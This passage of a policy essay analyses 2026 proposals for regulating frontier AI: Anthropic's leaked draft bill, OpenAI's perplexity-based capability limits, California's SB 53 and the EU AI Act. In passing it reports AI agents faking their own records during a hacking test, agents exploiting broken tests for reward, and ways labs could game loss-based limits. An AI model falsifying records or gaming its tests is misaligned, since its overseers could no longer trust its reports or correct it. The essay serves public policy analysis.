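| The harm is large enough | Yes, $2 billion is twice the minimum |
| The risk is foreseeable | Yes, the evaluators foresaw it |
| The risk is imminent | No, it is about a year away |

The government can block a model only if the model meets all four conditions, so it could not block this one, and the developer could release it the next day. The evaluators would not have to send the 72-hour report, because that duty also applies only to imminent risks.

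Ten months later the attack might be imminent, and the Commerce Department could act. By then thousands of businesses might depend on the model, so blocking it would do far more harm than blocking it before release. If someone had stolen or published the model's weights in the meantime, a court order could not get them back.

Requiring some urgency makes sense because almost any capable model might eventually contribute to $2 billion of damage, so without this condition officials could block whatever they liked. For slower dangers, the law could give them a weaker power, such as ordering a developer to add a safeguard by a deadline. Workplace safety law makes a similar distinction. Federal inspectors can seek a court order at once if they find a danger that could kill someone before the ordinary process runs its course, and they deal with other hazards through fines and deadlines. Anthropic's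 draft includes a version of the emergency power but does not give the Commerce Department a similar power to set and enforce safety standards.

A judge would also have to decide how likely the damage must be, because the word "risk" could cover both small and large chances. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $2 million, and a court would be unlikely to shut down a popular product over it. A one-in-ten chance of the same loss is an expected loss of $200 million, which is much harder to dismiss.

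The dollar amount is not especially high, and is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the word "imminent" and the procedure would together make a model hard to block.

Under that procedure, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since the department has to prove it to bring the case. But a law that lists only the harm from blocking a model could still influence a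 close decision.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave it good reason to want courts to check an official's claims about danger for themselves. Requiring courts to do this would also make it slower to stop a developer that really was dangerous.

### Pre-emption of state law

The draft would also pre-empt, or override, some state laws. According to Hashim, these would include laws that govern frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Laws on child safety and several other subjects would remain in force. These provisions resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's draft would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

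That could matter for cases like California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Under such a law, Attorney General Bonta could probably still accuse a developer of misleading the public and seek money from it, but he might not be able to get a state judge to suspend a dangerous model. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict the development of frontier models.

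Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic held that state rules should remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. The draft does not appear to meet that condition. It would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year. If he is right, the law could be out of date before most evaluators finish their first round of assessments.

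One national rule has advantages. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for New York, and fifty different reporting forms would waste time that its staff could spend on safety. Those are good reasons to pre-empt state reporting requirements, but they don't justify removing a state's power to stop a dangerous model when the federal power that replaces it is so narrow.

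### Anthropic's defence

Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Some of the angriest critics usually supported the company. Calvin wrote that the bill made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed within days to revise it.

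Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave the fullest defence of the draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz replied that a company's draft shows what it would settle for, and that Anthropic seemed willing to settle for too little.

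Cimino wrote that Congress should pre-empt state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised clearer wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also noted that some members of Congress won't support a bill unless it limits regulation. This is a reasonable point about how bills pass, but it better explains why a legislator might offer pre-emption late in a negotiation than why a safety-minded company would offer it at the start.

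The sharpest disagreement was over the power to halt a model. Cimino argued that this power is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, though he agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared it to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He worries about abuse too, but notes that the government already took Fable down in June, and thinks a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge would be much better.

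Some invented numbers show why Mowshowitz and Cimino disagree. Suppose shutting down a safe model for two weeks costs $500 million, and leaving a dangerous one running for two weeks causes $100 billion of damage. Acting first is worthwhile if officials are right more than about one time in 200. If the dangerous model would cause only $1 billion of damage, they need to be right more than a third of the time. Mowshowitz is thinking about the larger disaster, and Cimino, whose draft sets its minimum at $1 billion, may be thinking about the smaller one. Neither calculation includes the harm done by officials who threaten a shutdown to get something else from a company.

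Cimino also pointed out that the bill would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. This partly answers the critics, since Washington would lose no existing power to stop a model. It also undermines the protection Anthropic was seeking, because an official who could either persuade a federal judge or send another letter like Lutnick's would probably send the letter.

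Cimino said Anthropic had taken its thresholds for the size of harm from California law, and he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz agreed that the thresholds had always been a compromise, but thought the politics had changed since the Hugging Face break-in, which gave legislators a real example to cite.

Amodei later wrote in a post that the text went too far and that he had not read it. It is believable that he hadn't, since a chief executive can't read every draft that a policy team shares with Congress. But his criticism is at odds with the company's first response, in which a spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". If Amodei, who signs Anthropic's public essays, had not read the draft, legislators should judge the company by the text its staff bring them as well as by the essays.

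### The November plan and its waiting period

On November 30, Amodei published what he called an early outline for frontier AI legislation. It has five principles:

- requirements to assess a model's risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

The most original idea is the speed limit, which would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

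Without a wait, recursive self-improvement could in theory become extremely fast. If a lab needs 90 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next, the later models take 45 days, then 22.5, then about 11, and the endless series adds up to 180 days. In practice, chip shortages and the time needed for experiments would slow this down long before then. But with a 60-day wait, each round of self-improvement would take at least 60 days however capable the models became, so there could be at most six rounds a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

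The wait would affect ordinary progress less, since a lab could keep working with its older model. This makes the rule well aimed, because it would restrict labs only slightly if AI contributed modestly to research, and most if the danger Amodei describes were real.

Legislators would still have to define a "new model", since a company might train the same model for a few more weeks and call the result an update. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as helping, because a model that designs a new training method contributes far more than one that corrects spelling in the documentation. A wait is useful only if someone uses it to test the model. A law could require evaluators to report before the wait ends and let a regulator extend it if they find something serious.

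Congress would set the rules under this plan, since Amodei presents the principles as legislation. Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following them voluntarily, which lets others see whether the rules are practical but does not bind competitors.

### OpenAI's limits and what perplexity measures

OpenAI's memo of the same day proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's leaders wrote that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that the company must preserve humanity's control over its own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people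 AI can get*.

To tell when a model is near a threshold, developers need a way to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, so the quality of its predictions is a good guide to its progress.

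During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has never seen and record how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Here is an invented example with a text of four tokens:

| Token | Probability from a weaker model | Probability from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
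| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Average loss** | **1.04** | **0.46** |
| **Perplexity** | **2.83** | **1.58** |

The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction has a loss close to zero. The weaker model's losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average, which here is 2.83. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.83 equally likely options, so lower is better.

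OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports in German that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, models were starting to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities were about 2.7 and 2.1. This small drop could reflect a large gain in ability, because predicting the last few difficult tokens in a program may require understanding what the program is for.

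For example, the labs might agree not to train a model with a loss below, say, 0.70 until researchers can reliably monitor such a model. Each lab would check its loss during training and stop if it reached 0.70. Once the monitoring was good enough, the labs would agree on a lower limit.

A rule based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on computing power, such as the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of operations. Perplexity would capture much of that improvement, which a count of operations would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its rivals.

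### How the measure could mislead

The most detailed criticism came from one of those rivals. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve alongside a list of problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal capability index:

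| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores much higher. A limit at 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic also found that three successive versions of its Claude Sonnet model had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

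Limiting only pre-training could also push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. An agent that earns a reward by exploiting a broken test may learn to look for broken tests elsewhere.

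Outsiders also can't compare one lab's number with another's, because each lab measures its loss on its own code. A weaker model can have a lower loss on one company's short, repetitive functions than a stronger model has on a competitor's messy code. The average loss also depends on how a lab divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 300. If the lab splits the file into 300 tokens, the average loss is 1.0. If it splits the file into 400 tokens and the total stays the same, the average is 0.75. The model predicts the file equally well in both cases, but only one of them would violate a limit of 0.80.

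Labs normally want their models to look as good as possible, but a limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse. Kaplan warns that a developer could do this with almost no downside by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. An independent body could reduce the problem by running every lab's model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character instead of per token. It would need access to models before training is finished, which embedded evaluators could provide.

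Pachocki proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements, which partly answers this objection. Kaplan suggests that the other measurements should be a model's overall ability after training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's capability index also has a weakness, because it is one company's private score for a competitor's products.

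The larger gap in OpenAI's plan is that its rules are not yet specific enough for anyone to break. Constantin notes that the memo doesn't say where the first limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. OpenAI's leaders write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name an institution to do so. Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter about online learning, dismissed the memo as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is unfair to the idea, since a limit that moves is still a limit, but it is accurate in that the memo would not have stopped a company from doing anything on the day it came out.

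### Alarm and capture

These texts largely answer the complaint that people who warn about AI never say what they want. The draft bill specifies a dollar amount, a deadline, an agency and a court. A senator could vote on it or propose an amendment, such as changing the word "imminent". The waiting period is nearly as concrete, though it would need some definitions. The complaint still applies to OpenAI's memo, which describes a kind of rule but doesn't supply one.

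But some critics think the danger itself is exaggerated. Someone who finds Amodei's botnet forecast absurd will not change their mind just because he attached a plan to it. They would need evidence about what the models can do, which outside evaluators could provide better than Amodei can.

The charge of regulatory capture is easier to test against a detailed proposal. David Sacks's version of the charge is about fixed costs. If evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. If the cost were instead $500,000 for each model, a business with 40 small custom models would also pay $20 million. A law could spare smaller companies most of this cost by covering only models above a capability threshold, and Amodei proposes his principles for frontier AI. Whether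 Sacks is right therefore depends on where the threshold is, which Amodei would have to specify in his outline.

The limits on speed and capability are much less like regulatory capture. If every lab has to stop at the same loss, the leader stops first and its competitors catch up. A waiting period also shrinks a technical lead. If one lab is 180 days ahead and each round of improvement takes 90 days, it is two rounds ahead. If a waiting period stretches each round to 180 days, it is only one round ahead. A company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to propose either rule, although a company worried about falling behind might favor both.

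The draft bill looks worse because its main provisions would suit a large developer. Developers would choose and pay their own evaluators, the government could rarely use its blocking power, and the bill would remove stricter state laws. Mowshowitz concluded from the draft that Anthropic feared a government that enforced rules against Anthropic more than one that could not enforce rules against everyone. That fear may come more from the company's bad experience with the Trump administration than from greed, but the effect on the law would be the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* had already suggested in June that Anthropic was trying to set the terms of the debate while it fought the Pentagon and prepared to sell shares.

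The draft bill strengthened the charge of regulatory capture, because critics could point to clauses instead of guessing at motives. It also made the problem easier to fix. Within four days of Politico's report, lawyers and campaigners had found the worst provisions, and Anthropic had promised to rewrite some of them. Critics could review the text only because someone leaked the confidential draft. Congress could make such review routine by requiring companies to publish any bill text they give to legislators.

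## Rules made by legislatures: California and the European Union

Legislatures had already written rules for frontier AI when Anthropic and OpenAI drafted theirs. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments adopted the AI Act in 2024, and California passed the first American law on frontier AI in 2025. Both laws answer all five questions about a proposed rule, which none of the open letters did. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, but the EU's law lets a public body take a dangerous model off the market.

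### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill and, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, called its concerns "hypothetical".

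Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. His criticism of the threshold was fair, but it was a weak reason to leave the largest models without any rules.

He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later joined Anthropic. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency. Within weeks Wiener had rewritten a new bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

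*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the experts' approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The approach is meant for situations where acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

### What legislators dropped

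According to a California Assembly analysis from July 2025, SB 53 then required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The bill counted a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause $1 billion of damage. By September, legislators had made the bill slightly stricter by lowering the threshold to 50 people, but had weakened it much more by removing the audits.

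| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year, starting in 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Standard for release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The developer follows its own framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

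Winshell (2025) says in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill's official sponsors were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea, which lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on reporting incidents.

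### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a lab can't stay below the threshold by moving work out of pre-training. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

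A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
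- evade the control of its developer or user

The law's casualty threshold is far below the thousands in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. But the legal definition excludes a lot of harm because it covers only a "single incident". If criminals used a model for 1,000 unconnected frauds of $5 million each, the victims would lose $5 billion, but this would not legally be a catastrophe.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and decides whether to release a model. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally,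 every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. This duty also applies to models that a company never releases, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, if this results in death or injury. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no incident to report until someone was hurt or the thieves caused a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

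The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. However, these protections apply only to employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

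Only the attorney general can sue for a violation of SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model, such as one with $400 million in revenue, must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. The law firm Steptoe explains that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, suggests treating a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model has "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

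The Commission can also place a smaller model in the upper tier. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the Act, lists criteria including how many people use the model, how autonomous it is and which tools it can access. This deals with Newsom's objection to SB 1047 better than SB 53 does, because officials can act on a dangerous model even if it is small.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, though providers have until August 2027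 to comply for models that were already on sale.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. RiskTemplate (2026), a guide for compliance staff, had warned companies in May that they could therefore no longer put off complying.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

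The Act requires companies to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify which tests to run or how often. The Commission's AI Office therefore organised the writing of a Code of Practice and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it, including Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 participants joined, among them AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The companies that made the models also met the experts in separate workshops.

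The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025, about two months late. In the first draft, the risks that companies had to assess included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In March 2025, some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a code should not narrow what legislators had agreed. They had a good point about democracy, since nobody had elected the experts. The shorter list was easier to test for, but it left out automated AI research, which Amodei was warning by 2026 might be the most urgent danger.

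The code requires companies to have outside evaluators assess a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to obey the Act. Article 55 requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which makes the code stronger than the White House accord.

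### One model under both laws

Suppose a California company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It uses the model internally for four months, then sells access in California and the EU. Its tests suggest that the model might help a skilled criminal build a biological weapon.

| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company must already have a published framework that covers the model | It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations |
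| Internal use | It sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use | The duties may apply, depending on the use |
| Before or at release | It publishes its framework's risk assessments and their results in summary | It evaluates the model, reduces systemic risks and secures it. If it signed the code, it also sends the Commission a detailed report |
| Approval | None needed | None needed |
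| After a serious incident | It reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | It reports without undue delay, which the code translates into 2 to 15 days |
| Power to stop the model | None under SB 53 | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $600 million |

The EU's law is least clear about internal use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that building a model into the company's own working system can count as putting it on the market. Purely internal processes can be exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. A developer could therefore have duties under the Act for a model that answers its employees'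 questions, and perhaps none for the same model in a laboratory test, even though the test may be more dangerous.

If the company's framework permits a release despite the biological risk, SB 53 gives California no way to prevent it. The state can fine the company for hiding the test results or breaking its own rules, but not for setting lax rules and honestly following them. California could sue under other laws, as it did with OpenAI, but it would have to persuade a judge.

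The Commission could demand information, test the model itself and require more safeguards. If that failed, it could order the company to withdraw the model, and the company could challenge the order in the EU's courts. This gives a public body power over a release, but the company can start selling without waiting for the Commission's answer, and a recall could not retrieve weights the company had already published.

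With 5 × 10^25 operations instead, the same model would be in the EU's upper tier and outside SB 53 altogether.

### Have companies obeyed?

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework called for safeguards to prevent a model with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

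OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whoever was right, the dispute exposes a weakness in the law. Companies have a reason to write vague promises because the law holds them to what they write, and an outsider who disagrees with a company's reading can't take the company to court.

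A second set of accusations, made in September, was easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assessing each new model for the four risks in the EU's code (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to giving the model a risk tier for each. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had published no such tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework. That framework has no category for loss of control, a risk that was widely discussed after the break-in.

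OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments its framework calls for. The complaint therefore looks strong on Forlini's account. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, which is small for a company that can afford to train frontier models, so the bad publicity probably matters more to it.

The law fell short in the harder case of the Hugging Face break-in. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents were taking a test. A lawyer could dispute the last point, since the test measured hacking and the agents had also faked their own records, but the state did not read the law that way. Mission Local reports that SB 53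 also did not cover later incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill defined an incident to include a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It is much less certain that the bill's audits would have prevented the attack. An auditor who visited in the spring might have found the unmonitored tests, or might have reviewed only written policies.

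In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is welcome, though it came a year after OpenAI opposed the bill and a month after the break-in. When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53, although the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies.

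Better evidence should be available from January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing an anonymised annual report on incidents and the attorney general must start publishing one on whistleblowers' reports. If both are nearly empty, legislators will have to work out whether little went wrong or the definitions were too narrow. The events of 2026 make the second explanation more likely.

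### Are legislatures too slow?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the maker of a general-purpose model until more than five years after the proposal. This history supports the objection that legislatures are too slow for AI. Most of the Act's original text dealt with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

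California moved faster once its politicians agreed. Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025, Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026. The veto of SB 1047 caused most of the delay. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, which is a rough but reasonable guess.

Updating a law can be quicker than passing one. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new act, unless Parliament or the member governments object. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's method suits a number that goes out of date quickly, but elected representatives should make decisions such as whether to require a licence.

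*Regulating the Frontier*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. This is a good defence of SB 53 as a first law, but a weaker one of stopping there, because transparency alone can't stop a company from releasing a model that everyone can see is dangerous.

### Do they know enough?

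The eight members of Congress who called the concerns behind SB 1047 hypothetical misjudged how soon AI would become dangerous. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local in 2026 that they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna prefers a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning. But Wiener, also a legislator, saw the problem earlier than many people in the industry did, so the episode is poor evidence that politicians in general can't understand AI.

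Both laws also rely on experts. California borrowed its approach from a panel of scholars, and the EU has the AI Office and a scientific panel that can alert it to dangerous models. Such experts tend to change jobs. By the time Ziosi's report appeared, one member of its writing group had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. The state and both companies each gained someone who understood the law in detail, but the companies can usually pay more.

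### Small firms and different rules

SB 53 hardly affects small firms. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the law's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, and most of the duties apply only to firms that also have $500 million in revenue. By the same calculation, the EU's upper tier starts at about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Its lower tier starts at about $140,000, so the objection that regulation burdens small firms has some force there, though the duties in that tier are mainly paperwork and the Act exempts many open-source models from part of it.

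California's legislators spared smaller companies in SB 53, but wrote into the law that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

Critics of fragmentation complain that companies must follow different rules in different places. New York and Illinois passed laws similar to SB 53, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. A company can meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. OpenAI wrote a single framework for California and the EU, which suggests that the burden is manageable so far. Conflicting rules would be much worse, for example if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited. California addressed fragmentation within its own borders by overriding local laws adopted since the start of 2025 on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI.

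### The fight over pre-emption

Companies that dislike having several sets of rules have asked Congress for a single set. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that Republican and Democratic states kept legislating anyway.

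The dispute is now mostly about whether a federal law should be a floor, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which they could not. If Congress gave companies ten days to report an incident, a floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline but force California to shorten its 15-day one. Under a ceiling, New York would have to accept ten days too. Anthropic's draft bill of October was closer to a ceiling for frontier AI, but in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor.

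While federal rules are untested, it is better for them to set a minimum that states can exceed than a limit on what states can require. California's mistakes with SB 53 are easier to spot because New York chose a different deadline. Under a federal limit, a weak definition of an "incident" would leave every state unaware of the same events. The argument for a limit will be stronger if Congress passes a strong law and an agency shows that it can enforce it.

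### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. More than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared about electricity bills and not about frontier models.

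AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On November 12, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader, for the post of majority leader. A week later, Senator Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both of them that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and asked for a plan for "day one" (Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee on AI in September (Keith, 2026).

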